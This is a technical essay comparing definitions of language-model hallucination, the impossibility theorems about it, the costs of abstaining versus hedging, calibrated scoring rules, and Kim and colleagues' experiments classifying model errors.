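Xu defines hallucination by the origin of the error and counts two types. In *false memorisation*, the output contradicts a fact in the training data. In *false generalisation*, the model extends what it has learned to a case the data didn't cover, and gets it wrong. He excludes errors caused by a change in the world, which he calls outdated knowledge. For example, a model that names Chang'an as the capital of China has learned something that used to be true.

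Hedging doesn't change where the error came from, so the hedged wrong title is still a hallucination. It could be either type, depending on whether the real title was in the training data, which the editor can't know. The lucky guess is a generalisation that happened to succeed, so it is not a hallucination. Xu stresses that the difference is small, because nothing in training shows which of two equally good fits to the data will match later cases.

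This definition separates errors that need different remedies. The confident-error definition groups a stale fact with an invented one if the model states both flatly, although a newer document would correct the first. False memorisation is correctable in principle because the facts in the training data are finite, but Xu argues that false generalisation is not, because a system in an "open world" will always meet situations unlike those in its past. His example is Bertrand Russell's turkey, which infers from being fed every day that it always will be, and is then slaughtered.

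Xu rejects abstention as a general remedy. He argues that a system that has learned that 1 + 1 = 2 and that doubling a number means adding it to itself should work out twice one, not reply "I don't know". This is a good argument against abstaining whenever the answer isn't in memory, but it doesn't apply to hedging. A system that generalises will sometimes be wrong, but it can still warn of possible errors by indicating how unsure it is. Xu himself grants that models could avoid many supposedly inevitable wrong answers by admitting ignorance.

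In *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024), Hicks, Humphries and Slater use "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech produced without concern for whether it is true. They object to "hallucination" because it suggests that the model is trying to describe the world and misperceiving it. On their account, hedged errors, lucky guesses and correct answers that the model gives every time are all bullshit, because the same process produced them.

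This view treats a lucky guess as faulty, which the confident-error definition does not. But if every answer has the same fault, identifying it doesn't help the editor decide which titles to check or give researchers a rate to compare between models. The claim that models are indifferent to truth can also be partly tested. If a model's hedges reliably separated its right answers from its wrong ones, its output would be responsive to truth in at least one useful sense, even if the model cared about nothing.

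### Asking what the answer does to the reader

Medical researchers often define hallucination by its possible consequences. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025; a different group from Kim and colleagues, October 2026) counts as hallucination any instance in which a model generates "misleading medical content". In one of its examples, a model recommends amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, for a patient whose notes record a severe penicillin allergy.

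Suppose the model had written "Amoxicillin might be suitable, but I am not sure." This hedged error is a hallucination if it misleads despite the hedge, which will depend on whether the reader is, say, a pharmacist or a worried parent. A lucky guess at the right drug is not misleading, so it doesn't count as a hallucination. It would count under the stricter medical definition in the review *A roadmap for medical large language models*, which includes plausible content "unsupported by evidence" as well as incorrect content. Doctors have reason to want the stricter definition, since a recommendation without grounds is hard to weigh against other evidence even if it later proves right.

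Defining hallucination by its effects also reveals a weakness in the case for hedging. Kim and colleagues value a hedge because it prompts the reader to check, but it is much less useful to a reader who can't. Kim, Jeong and colleagues observe that patients may lack the expertise to assess medical advice, while clinicians are more likely to notice a subtle mistake.

These definitions are broad, which makes them vague. *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* notes that the clinical definition goes beyond factual accuracy to include biased conclusions, reasoning errors and potential harm. *Addressing benchmarking gaps in large language models for health and medicine* lists seven kinds of medical hallucination, including outdated facts, which Xu excludes, and failure to follow instructions, which need not involve a false statement.

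Even a simple example can be hard to judge. Kim, Jeong and colleagues reprint a case in which a patient denied having any edema (swelling caused by trapped fluid) and a model wrote in its summary that she denied leg swelling. They call leg swelling a hallucinated symptom because edema can affect any part of the body, but a patient who denies any edema has arguably denied it in her legs too. Differences in definition make results hard to combine, which is partly why *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, a review of 21 sources, did not pool their numbers.

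### Which fixes count as success

The choice of definition determines which fixes can succeed, before anybody runs an experiment. The table below starts from one unhedged wrong answer and supposes that each fix does exactly what its designers intended:

- *More knowledge*: the model now gives the right answer from memory.
- *Retrieval*: the model finds a document containing the right answer and repeats it.
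- *Abstention*: the model says "I don't know" instead.
- *Hedging*: the wrong answer stays, with a hedge that matches the model's low intrinsic confidence.
- *Blanket disclaimer*: the wrong answer stays, with a sentence that the model adds to everything.
- *Detector*: a separate program leaves the wrong answer in place and displays a warning beside it. (A detector that blocked the answer would have the same result as abstention.)

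"Yes" means that the hallucination has gone.

| Definition | More knowledge | Retrieval | Abstention | Hedging | Blanket disclaimer | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident error, any-hedge standard | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the warning is part of the answer |
| Confident error, faithful standard | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Only if the warning matches the model's confidence |
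| Any factual error | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Unfaithful to a source | Only if the source agrees | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Inaccurate world modelling | Yes, if W is the real world | Yes | Yes | Not counted, unless the hedge is a number | No | No |
| False memorisation or generalisation | Yes | Yes | Yes, at the cost of generalising | No | No | No |
| Misleading medical content | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless silence misleads | Depends on the reader | Depends on the reader | Depends on the reader |
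| Indifference to truth | No | No | No | No | No | No |

Only the confident-error definition clearly counts hedging an error as a reduction in hallucination. Suppose a developer trains a model to hedge 40 percent of the errors it used to state flatly, and changes nothing else. Its hallucination rate falls by 40 percent under that definition but does not change if every factual error counts. Liu and colleagues ask what a claim to have reduced hallucinations "by 40%" measures, and in this case it could measure only a change in wording.

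The "Yes" for hedging under the faithful standard doesn't apply to honest mistakes. Those require more knowledge or retrieval, or a detector that uses something other than the model's consistency.

A model that answered "I don't know" to every question would have a hallucination rate of zero, or close to it, under every definition in the table except the last. None of the rates is a safe target unless evaluators also count the model's correct answers.

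### What 91 papers meant by the word

To find out which definitions researchers use, Kim and colleagues collected every text-based paper with "hallucination" in its title from five leading conferences between 2021 and 2025: ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR, which cover machine learning, and ACL and EMNLP, which cover language technology. They assigned each of the 91 papers to one of four definitions. The last two columns of the table below group the papers they list by year of publication.

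| Definition assigned | Papers | Share | 2021–2023 | 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident error | 32 | 35% | 3 | 29 |
| Any factual error | 36 | 40% | 4 | 32 |
| Output unfaithful to the source | 19 | 21% | 10 | 9 |
| Output inconsistent with itself | 4 | 4% | 0 | 4 |
| All | 91 | 100% | 17 | 74 |

Researchers use the two definitions that concern false claims about the world almost equally often. Until 2023, most papers defined hallucination by faithfulness to a source, though the early papers are few. Only about one in eight papers published since then do so. On these figures, the 2026 proposals defend a usage that was already common, though slightly less common than its rival.

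But the 35 percent probably overstates support for the confident-error definition, because Kim and colleagues' main text describes this group as papers that define hallucination as a "confident or plausible error". Kim and colleagues reject plausibility as a boundary. A definition of hallucinations as "plausible but false" would also cover hedged falsehoods, unless it explicitly excluded them.

Descriptions that do mention confidence can be just as ambiguous. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), a broad survey outside the audit, introduces hallucination as stating incorrect "facts" with high confidence. High confidence could be a criterion here, or only a description of how the errors usually sound.

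The way the papers used their definitions supports this doubt. Kim and colleagues also recorded whether each paper distinguished hallucination from uncertainty. Of the 32 papers in the confident-error group, 15 did so at least in part, 7 used uncertainty signals as a stand-in for hallucination, and 10 treated all incorrect outputs alike. The count of 15 is generous because it includes papers that acknowledged the distinction without building it into their methods. One of the 7 is a 2025 paper by Hazel Kim, the audit's lead author, and four colleagues.

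The four categories also hide differences between definitions. Kim and colleagues place HalluLens, a set of hallucination tests, under "any factual error", whereas Liu and colleagues describe it as measuring hallucination against the model's training data. Training data contains falsehoods, so an answer can match it and still be false. Another pair of coders might have sorted some papers differently, and the audit reports no measure of agreement between coders. *SemEval-2024 Shared Task 6* (2024), a competition in detecting hallucinations, found that people disagree about whether individual outputs are hallucinations and concluded that hallucination is a matter of degree.

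Selecting papers by title may skew the percentages. Researchers who see the central fault as misplaced confidence might use "calibration", "uncertainty" or "abstention" in their titles instead of "hallucination". The audit would miss those papers and make the confident-error view look rarer than it is. It would also miss papers by researchers who avoid the word "hallucination" because they dislike it, which could distort the shares in either direction.

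### What authors say they should do

Kim and colleagues also surveyed 24 researchers who had first-authored hallucination papers at leading conferences, before telling them the study's hypotheses. Of these, 23 said hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only four said their own work had distinguished the two.

The gap is too wide to be due to the small sample size. Still, if the 24 were a random sample, the true share of authors who had drawn the distinction could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 37 percent. The sample may not be representative, because taking part was voluntary and authors who care about definitions may have been more willing to answer.

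A bigger difficulty is that "uncertainty" in this part of the paper covers both uncertainty that a model expresses in words and uncertainty that researchers estimate from its internal probabilities. One of the 23 could therefore have agreed because a low probability is not in itself a false statement, and still count a hedged wrong title as a hallucination. The survey shows that authors want a distinction between hallucination and uncertainty, but not that they would accept this one.

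When asked which dimensions matter most for classifying hallucinations, 19 of the 24 respondents chose whether the model lacks the relevant knowledge or misapplies it, and 18 chose whether the error comes from training or from how the model generates its answer. Both dimensions concern causes, which Xu is more interested in than Yona and colleagues are.

### An earlier audit

Narayanan Venkit, Chakravorti and colleagues (2024) found in *Confidently Nonsensical?* that the field had no shared definition of hallucination. They searched the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology, for papers up to 19 March 2024 that mentioned hallucination, fabrication or confabulation. They retrieved 164 papers and kept the 103 that were substantially about the subject.

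Only 44 of these papers (42.7 percent) defined hallucination, and 29 followed an existing framework. Yet 87 tried to measure it, so at least 43 tried to measure it without defining it. The audit found 31 different ways of framing the concept, built from a few recurring attributes. One was confidence, which Narayanan Venkit and colleagues described as the absence of modifiers or qualifiers that express uncertainty. That description nearly matches the any-hedge standard and predates the 2026 proposals by two years.

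Definitions also varied by task. Papers on summarisation and on turning data into text mostly defined hallucination by comparison with a source, while papers on conversational systems, the largest group at 38, added factual accuracy as a criterion. This fits the shift in the later audit, since fewer papers had a source to define the term against as research moved towards chatbots that answer from memory.

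The two audits measure different things, so 42.7 percent and 35 percent aren't directly comparable. The first counts papers that state any definition, and the second sorts papers by which definition they use. But the earlier result raises a question about how Kim and colleagues assigned a definition to all 91 papers, since their scheme has no category for papers that never give one. Papers with "hallucination" in the title may define it more often than those in the 2024 sample. But if many gave no definition, the coders must have inferred one from the methods, and they would most naturally have put a paper that only marked answers right or wrong under "any factual error".

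## The mathematical case for letting models hedge

Yona and colleagues argue for hedging in two steps. First, language models will keep making errors. Second, a model can't reliably tell which of its answers are wrong, so it can avoid stating errors only by also withholding many right answers. For the first step they cite several impossibility theorems, which prove that certain models must make errors but not that every model must state its errors confidently.

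### A world built to defeat the model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) represents the world as a function *f* that gives exactly one correct output for every input. A language model is a computer program trained on examples to match *f*. It hallucinates if, however many examples it has seen, its output still differs from *f*'s on at least one input.

Their proof uses diagonalisation, a method that Georg Cantor devised to compare the sizes of infinite sets. List every model at every stage of its training, list every question, and then choose the truth so that each model gets at least one question wrong. With three models and three yes-or-no questions, it works like this:

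| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **Yes** | No | No |
| Model 2 | Yes | **Yes** | No |
| Model 3 | No | No | **No** |
| Truth | No | No | Yes |

The truth about each question is the opposite of the answer in bold, so Model 1 is wrong on question 1, Model 2 on question 2 and Model 3 on question 3. The same construction works for an infinite list of models. If the truth about each question instead differs from the answer of every model up to that point in the list, each model is wrong on infinitely many questions.

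This proof fixes the models first and then chooses a truth that they get wrong. It therefore shows that every model errs in some possible world, but not that the model errs about our world, or how often. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (Suzuki et al., 2025) addresses the question of frequency. According to Bowen Xu, who proposed the definition based on false memorisation and false generalisation, the paper proves that enough good data and suitable algorithms can bring the probability of hallucination arbitrarily close to zero. Xu adds that real questions and answers have a limited length, so there are only finitely many of them, and a model could in theory learn them all.

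Xu and colleagues treat abstention inconsistently. Their formal definition counts "I don't know" as a hallucination, but when they discuss practical implications, they allow a model to decline any number of questions and concede that a model that never answers never hallucinates. If declining does not count as hallucinating, the theorem applies only to a model that eventually answers a question outside its training data.

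Under the theorem, a wrong answer is still an error when the model puts "I think" in front of it. But a model that marked every answer beyond its training data as a guess would make no confident errors there, even when its guesses were wrong. Xu and colleagues also exempt models that consult a database or another outside source, since their proof covers only what a model learns from training examples.

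A later paper, *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026), proves a limit on how much a model can answer if it abstains to avoid errors. For some pairs of question sets, no program can give the right answer to every question in both, so a program that never errs must leave some of those questions unanswered. This limit applies to answers that are guaranteed to be correct. It doesn't rule out hedged answers, which carry no such guarantee. Like the diagonal argument, the result concerns what is possible in the worst case and doesn't estimate how often real models go wrong.

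### Facts that appear only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, derive an actual rate of error. They consider arbitrary facts, such as what a named person had for lunch last Tuesday, which nobody can work out from other facts. Their argument has three steps:

1. New text will contain some arbitrary facts that the training data lacked. A classical estimate, due to Alan Turing and I. J. Good, puts their share at about the share of training facts that appeared exactly once.
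2. A model that matches the statistics of its training text will devote about that share of its output to statements it has never seen.
3. The model can't tell which unseen statements are true, and the false ones vastly outnumber the true ones. Nearly all of that output will therefore be false.

In the simplest version, with a probability of at least 99 percent,

hallucination rate ≥ share of facts seen once − miscalibration − 300 × (true statements ÷ false statements) − 7/√*n*,

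where *n* is the number of training documents. If half of all lunch reports appear only once, a well-calibrated model will invent about half of the lunches it reports. The proof assumes that the training data contains no errors, that each document states at most one fact, that the model receives no prompt, and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. *Innovation* (2026) points out that a version with weaker assumptions becomes empty once the training set is too large relative to the number of unseen statements.

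"Calibrated" here describes how closely the model's output matches the frequencies of real text, not, as it usually does, how closely its stated confidence matches its accuracy. A model that learned to answer "I don't know" where its training text gave a date would be miscalibrated in this sense, even if its stated confidence perfectly matched its accuracy. Kalai and Vempala note that a model is unlikely to stop partway and admit ignorance if its training text contains no such retractions.

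They also warn against concluding that hallucination is inevitable, because further training can reduce it by moving the model away from the statistics of its original training text. They reprint OpenAI's charts of GPT-4 on a multiple-choice exam, which show that calibration was good before reinforcement learning and worse afterwards. The charts are only suggestive, since they measure confidence in exam answers and not the kind of calibration in the theorem.

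The theorem doesn't explain the invented dissertation titles very well either. Kalai and Vempala observe that publication titles tend to appear many times, in CVs, library indexes and university pages, so there is no statistical reason for a model to invent them. The same is presumably true of the title of Adam Kalai's dissertation. A model may still get it wrong for other reasons, such as having too little capacity to store it.

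### Adding questions and "I don't know"

Kalai and colleagues extended this result in 2025 to models that receive questions and may abstain. They start from a simpler task, in which a program has to sort valid responses from errors. Half of the test items are valid and half are randomly chosen errors. Any language model can do this sorting if we count it as accepting the responses to which it gives a high enough probability. They prove that

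error rate ≥ 2 × sorting error rate − (valid responses ÷ erroneous responses) − δ,

where δ is the difference between the probability that the model gives to the responses it accepts and the probability they have in the training text. It is small for a *base model*, one that has only learned to imitate text and has had no further training. A model that can't sort true birthdays from false ones will therefore also produce false ones.

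For arbitrary facts the bound becomes

error rate ≥ share of questions seen once − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ,

where *E* is the number of possible wrong answers to a question and *N* is the number of training examples. A birthday has 364 wrong dates. Suppose that 20 percent of 100 million training examples are birthdays seen only once, and that δ is zero. The model must then be wrong at least 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015, or 18 percent, of the time. The 2023 bound would guarantee nothing here, because 300 ÷ 364 is already 0.82.

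This bound holds even though "I don't know" counts as a valid response. A model that always abstained would make no errors, but it would poorly imitate text in which people state birthdays, so its δ would be large. Kalai and colleagues therefore conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. A program that answered questions using a calculator and a database of answers, and replied "I don't know" to everything else, would never hallucinate.

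The theorem can be extended to hedged answers in two ways. If a hedged wrong date counts as an error, the bound covers it like any other error. If it counts as valid, as the confident-error definition suggests, each birthday question has 367 valid responses (the true date, "I don't know" and 365 hedged dates) and only 364 errors, the confident wrong dates. The correction for valid responses then exceeds 1, and the theorem no longer guarantees any errors.

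Yona and colleagues observe, however, that base models rarely express doubt, because they learn from text written in an authoritative tone. If a model almost never produces hedged dates, we can leave them out of the list of possible responses, and the original bound applies again. Imitating text therefore produces confident errors, but later training can turn them into abstentions or hedges.

None of these theorems shows that a model can't tell which of its answers are wrong. Kalai and Vempala cite research in which models' own signals helped identify hallucinations, and they consider it consistent with their result. The second step of Yona and colleagues' argument therefore needs a different kind of evidence.

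### What abstaining costs

Yona and colleagues simulated 25,000 answers, a quarter of them wrong, to estimate how much utility a model loses by abstaining. They drew each right answer's confidence score from a Beta(1.8, 1) distribution, which is weighted towards high values, and each wrong answer's from a Beta(1, 1.3) distribution, which is weighted towards low ones. The two distributions overlap heavily, giving an AUROC of about 0.71. They then adjusted the scores until they were almost perfectly calibrated, so that any remaining loss would be due to the scores' failure to separate right answers from wrong ones.

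The cost can be worked out directly from the two distributions. If the model abstains on every answer with an original score below *x*, then

- the share of all questions that it answers wrongly is 0.25 × (1 − *x*)^1.3, and
- the share of right answers that it loses is *x*^1.8.

Reducing wrong answers from 25 to 5 percent of all questions requires (1 − *x*)^1.3 = 0.2, so *x* ≈ 0.71. This cut-off also loses 0.71^1.8, or about 54 percent, of the right answers. Yona and colleagues' simulation gave 52 percent, and the small difference presumably reflects random sampling and the calibration step. After calibration, the cut-off corresponds to a confidence of about 82 percent, so the model would have to withhold answers with a four-in-five chance of being right.

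The 5 percent target is also less strict than it sounds, because it is a share of all questions, including those on which the model abstains. When the model withholds 52 percent of its right answers, it still answers 36 percent of questions correctly and 5 percent incorrectly, or 41 percent in total. About 12 percent of the answers that reach the user (0.05 ÷ 0.41), or roughly one in eight, are therefore still wrong. The table below, calculated from the formulas, shows how the share of right answers withheld rises.

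| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | Right answers lost | Wrong answers, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0% | 25% |
| 10% | 29% | 16% |
| 5% | 54% | 13% |
| 1% | 85% | 8% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 5% |

A user who wants 95 percent of the answers she receives to be right would lose nearly all of the model's knowledge.

Better discrimination reduces the share of correct answers a model must withhold. For the same target of wrong answers on 5 percent of all questions, Yona and colleagues put that share at about 28 percent with an AUROC of 0.85, and below 5 percent only once the AUROC reaches about 0.95. These figures don't depend much on the choice of Beta distributions. Using two bell curves of equal width instead gives about 52, 27 and 7 percent at AUROCs of 0.71, 0.85 and 0.95.

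But AUROC alone doesn't determine how many right answers a model loses by hedging. Model B from the earlier calibration example has an AUROC of about 0.81, and it loses 25 percent of its right answers when it reduces its errors from 40 to 5 percent of questions. If the confidence scores for right and wrong answers followed two bell curves with the same AUROC, the model would lose about 46 percent to reach the same target. B does better because its low-confidence half contains nearly all of its errors. For this reason, Yona and colleagues recommend that researchers publish the whole curve of right answers lost against errors.

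### How well models tell right answers from wrong ones

Published AUROCs mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions, according to Yona and colleagues' review. They cite three studies:

- Farquhar and co-authors averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task. They used semantic entropy, which measures how much the meaning of a model's answers varies when someone asks the same question repeatedly.
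- Savage and co-authors found that GPT-4 reached at most 0.79 on medical questions.
- Kang and co-authors found only 0.68 to 0.72 for GPT-4o-mini when it wrote biographies, a task that involves many obscure facts.

On the bell-curve model, an AUROC of 0.79 corresponds to losing about 38 percent of correct answers through abstention. That supports the claim that abstaining sacrifices many correct answers, but three studies are a small basis for a general limit. They appeared in 2024 and 2025, and GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini are now several generations old. The AUROC also depends on the questions: the same model will score higher on a test that mixes very easy questions with very hard ones than on a test of uniformly obscure facts. Yona and colleagues present as a conjecture their claim that models may never tell their correct answers from their errors well enough, and these studies don't establish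 it.

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) goes further, arguing that a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, has no internal state corresponding to "I do not know" and abstains only when a prompt resembles earlier examples of abstaining. But if models had no information about which of their answers were wrong, their AUROCs would be close to 0.5, and the published figures are well above that. Models have a real but imperfect signal of their errors. The case for hedging depends on both properties, because hedges would tell the reader nothing if there were no signal, and the model could abstain on all its errors if the signal were perfect.

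### From the model's decision to the reader's

In the earlier example of answers with a 60 percent chance of being right, hedging keeps the right answers that abstaining would lose. Yona and colleagues write that the trade-off between trust and utility "dissolves" once hedged errors stop counting as hallucinations. This is true under their definition, since a model could reach a hallucination rate of zero without withholding any answers. But someone still has to decide what to do with an answer that has a 60 percent chance of being right.

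Suppose a student and a collector both ask for a dissertation title. The student wants to search for it in a library catalogue. She gains 1 point if the title is right and loses 1 if it is wrong. The collector wants to order a printed copy that he can't return, so he gains 1 point if the title is right and loses 4 if it is wrong. If they act on a title that is 60 percent likely to be right, the student gains an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points and the collector loses an average of 1.6 − 0.6 = 1 point.

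If the model abstains, both readers score zero. If it states the title flatly and both believe it, the student gains 0.2 and the collector loses 1. If it says it is 60 percent sure, the student acts on the answer and the collector doesn't, which is the best result for each of them. Neither abstaining nor answering flatly can achieve this, because both readers would then do the same thing.

A reader who gains 1 point from acting on a right answer and loses *L* points from acting on a wrong one should act only if the chance of being right is above *L*/(1 + *L*). This threshold is 50 percent for the student and 80 percent for the collector. The next table shows the points each reader would earn by applying these thresholds to the simulated model's answers to 100 questions, again calculated from the exact distributions.

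| What the model does | Student | Collector |
|---|---|---|
| States every answer flatly, and both readers act on all of them | +50 | −25 |
| Abstains below 82% confidence and states the rest flatly | +30 | +15 |
| Gives every answer with its calibrated confidence | +52 | +15 |

Hedging gives the student slightly more than flat answers do, and the collector about as much as abstention does, so nearly all of the gain goes to the student. The collector still ignores about 46 percent of the right answers because they fall below his threshold. He faces the same trade-off curve as before, except that he, rather than the model, now chooses the cut-off.

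Hedging can improve on that curve if the reader can check an answer. Suppose checking a title takes 0.3 points off the reader's score and always reveals whether the title is right. Checking a title that is 60 percent likely to be right is then worth 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3 points to either reader, which is better than acting on it unchecked or ignoring it. If the model states the title flatly and the readers take it to be 95 percent certain, neither will think it worth checking, and if the model abstains, they have no title to check.

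This advantage depends on how much a candidate answer helps. A candidate dissertation title may not help much, since searching a catalogue for the author's name would find the title anyway. Candidates help more when the answer is hard to find but easy to check, such as which novel a half-remembered line comes from.

### Confidence has to track the truth

The student benefits only if "60 percent sure" means roughly a 60 percent chance of being right. Faithful uncertainty doesn't guarantee that, because it only requires the wording to match how consistently the model gives the same answer. A model might repeat an answer in 60 percent of samples when such answers are right only 30 percent of the time. The student would still act on them and lose an average of 0.4 points per answer, so she would be better off if the model abstained.

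The collector is more exposed to consistently held errors, like those of the earlier model that repeated its answers in 95 percent of samples but was right only 60 percent of the time. A faithful model will state such answers with 95 percent confidence, and he will act on them and lose 1 point on average. In their own 60 percent example, Yona and colleagues write that 60 percent of the answers are right *if* the confidence is well calibrated.

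A model's behaviour can depart far from the truth when every available answer is wrong. *When Confidence Fails* (2026) removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions, so that a model ought to abstain. GPT-5 had a hallucination rate of 0.808, meaning that it usually chose a wrong option instead. The rates for a LLaMA and a Mistral model were 0.798 and 0.762. These rates would probably be lower for open questions, because a list of options encourages a model to pick one. They also don't show how consistently each model chose the same option, and faithful wording would mislead the reader only where the choice was consistent.

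A better confidence signal would help, but it would have limits too. Bowen Xu argues that a program trained to detect hallucinations has to generalise to new cases, just as the original model does, and will sometimes fail. Yona and colleagues are similarly sceptical of using probes to detect truth in a model's internal state. These limits matter less for hedging than for eliminating errors, because an imperfect hedge can still be useful. The signal has to be roughly calibrated on the kind of question the reader is asking and vary enough to separate the answers she should use from those she shouldn't.

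### Scoring rules that reward a hedge

A model learns to hedge only if its training or evaluation rewards hedging. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is never the best choice under binary grading, which gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. Even a guess with a 1 percent chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know".

They propose telling the model in advance to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold *t*. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

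*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*).

This is positive exactly when *p*(1 − *t*) is greater than (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. Answering therefore pays only above the threshold. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 50 percent, 3 points at 75 percent and 9 points at 90 percent. (Kalai and colleagues print 2 points for 75 percent, but that penalty would produce a threshold of 67 percent.)

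The student and the collector already use this rule, with thresholds of 50 and 80 percent. If each could tell the model their threshold, it could abstain at the right point for each, and they would do as well as with hedged answers. Hedging is more useful when readers don't know their threshold in advance, when several people read the same answer, or when a reader wants a candidate to check.

However, the threshold rule gives the model no reason to hedge. It scores each response only as right, wrong or "I don't know", so above the threshold a hedged answer earns the same as an unhedged one.

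A *proper scoring rule* grades a model's stated confidence directly, and the model gets its best expected score by stating the probability it actually assigns to its answer. The best-known example is the Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting. The penalty is (*y* − *c*)², where *c* is the stated confidence and *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For an answer with a 60 percent chance of being right, the expected penalty is 0.24 if the model states 60 percent, but about 0.36 if it states 95 percent.

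The Brier score has a loophole when the model also chooses the answer, because the model could offer an absurd title with zero confidence and receive no penalty. Awarding a point for a correct answer and subtracting the Brier penalty closes the loophole, giving a score of *y* − (*y* − *c*)². If the model honestly states its probability *p* of being right, its expected score is *p*², so it does best by giving its most probable answer and stating that answer's true probability.

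This score is closely related to the threshold rule. Suppose a model states a confidence *c* to many readers whose thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and every reader with a threshold below *c* acts on the answer. Score each reader's outcome by the threshold rule, multiplied by 1 − *t*, where *t* is that reader's threshold, so that the penalties don't become infinite. The average over all readers is *c* − *c*²/2 if the answer is right and −*c*²/2 if it is wrong, which is half of *y* − (*y* − *c*)². This Brier-type score therefore rewards a model for serving readers across the whole range of thresholds, rather than only those at the single threshold used by a threshold rule.

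The table below compares the expected scores for an answer with a 60 percent chance of being right. It treats an unhedged answer as a claim of 95 percent confidence.

| Response | Binary grading | Threshold of 50% | Threshold of 75% | Brier-type score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat answer | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | 0.24 |
| "I am 60 percent sure" | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | 0.36 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

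Only the Brier-type score distinguishes the hedged answer from the flat one. It also gives almost no credit to answers that are unlikely to be right. An honest answer with a 5 percent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.0025, so a small penalty for taking up the reader's time would make "I don't know" the better response.

Such a score requires a number, and most hedges don't contain one. An evaluator has to decide what confidence "I think" expresses, and readers may interpret it differently. The score also rewards accuracy, not faithfulness. Suppose a model repeats an answer in 60 percent of samples and says it is 60 percent sure, so that its wording matches its intrinsic confidence perfectly. If such answers are right only 30 percent of the time, the expected score is 2 × 0.3 × 0.6 − 0.6² = 0, the same as for abstaining.

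## Experiments that separate confident errors from admitted uncertainty

Hedging helps a reader only if a model hedges mainly on its wrong answers. Researchers can test this by collecting a model's errors and separating the questions on which it sometimes admits ignorance from those on which it never does. Kim and colleagues did this with two small open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemma 3 12B, using short factual questions from the public benchmarks TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They then ran each group of errors through 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations. The models had to answer from memory, although some of the methods supplied outside knowledge.

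### Sorting errors by rephrasing

Suppose a model gives the wrong title for Adam Kalai's dissertation. Kim and colleagues would ask for the title again in up to 30 paraphrases, under several instructions and with different amounts of randomness in the choice of words. They would then label the question in one of three ways:

- *Semantic illusion*: at least one version of the question produces the right title.
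- *Expressed uncertainty*: no version produces the right title, but at least one produces an admission of ignorance.
- *Confabulation*: every version produces a wrong title with no admission of ignorance.

Semantic illusions and confabulations count as hallucinations, while expressed uncertainty does not. The term "semantic illusion" comes from psychology. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, many people answer "two", even though they know the ark was Noah's. "Confabulation" is a clinical term for false accounts that patients with memory disorders give to fill gaps in their memory.

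Kim and colleagues take a semantic illusion as a sign that the model has the knowledge and fails to apply it, but one right answer among dozens of attempts is weak evidence of knowledge. If a model guesses at random among ten plausible universities, and each of ten paraphrases gives it a fresh guess, it will name the right one at least once about 65 percent of the time. Real attempts are not independent, so the risk is smaller, but luck could still explain some of the results. In the median case, Gemma was right on about 5 of 30 variants and Llama on about 4. Kim and colleagues checked that the paraphrases did not make the right answer more likely, which rules out hints in the wording but does not rule out lucky guesses.

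The confabulation label is just as provisional, because another paraphrase might produce the right answer and change the label to semantic illusion. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the confabulation rate as an upper limit on how often the model cannot reach the right answer. In practice, labels based on ten paraphrases mostly matched those based on all 30.

### The effect of one extra instruction

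Kim and colleagues labelled the errors twice. In the first round, they used three instructions that each required an answer and nothing else. In the second, they added a fourth: "Give the most likely factual answer. If uncertain, say: I don't know."

| Label | Share of errors, round 1 | Share of errors, round 2 | Missed by detectors, round 1 | Missed by detectors, round 2 | Corrected, round 1 | Corrected, round 2 |
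|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic illusion | 62% | 64% | 35.6% | 35.9% | 29.5% | 30.4% |
| Confabulation | 36% | 4% | 34.2% | 50.4% | 3.9% | 2.2% |
| Expressed uncertainty | 2% | 32% | 22.9% | 30.8% | 0% | 0.4% |

The "missed" columns give the average share of errors that seven uncertainty-based detectors failed to flag. The "corrected" columns give the share of flagged errors that uncertainty-based methods turned into right answers.

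Kim and colleagues counted wrong responses to the original prompt as errors and used the fourth instruction only to decide how to label them. With that instruction, confabulations fell from 36 to 4 percent of errors, and expressed uncertainty rose from 2 to 32 percent. The share of errors that count as hallucinations therefore fell from 98 to 68 percent. Because the original answers did not change, this fall doesn't show that more answers became right, or even that any wrong answer was revised to express uncertainty.

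The labels also differ greatly from the paper's own definition of hallucination, because they apply to questions rather than answers. A question that moved from confabulation to expressed uncertainty must have received an unhedged wrong answer under every prompt in round 1, including the original one. That original answer is still a confident error. Expressed uncertainty made up only 2 percent of errors in round 1, so about 30 of the 32 percentage points in round 2 must come from such questions. If Kim and colleagues had applied their definition to the original answers, they would have found the same hallucination rate in both rounds.

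The opposite mistake is to count an original "I don't know" as a hallucination because a paraphrase produced the right answer. This was probably rare, since the models seldom gave such answers unless the prompt encouraged them.

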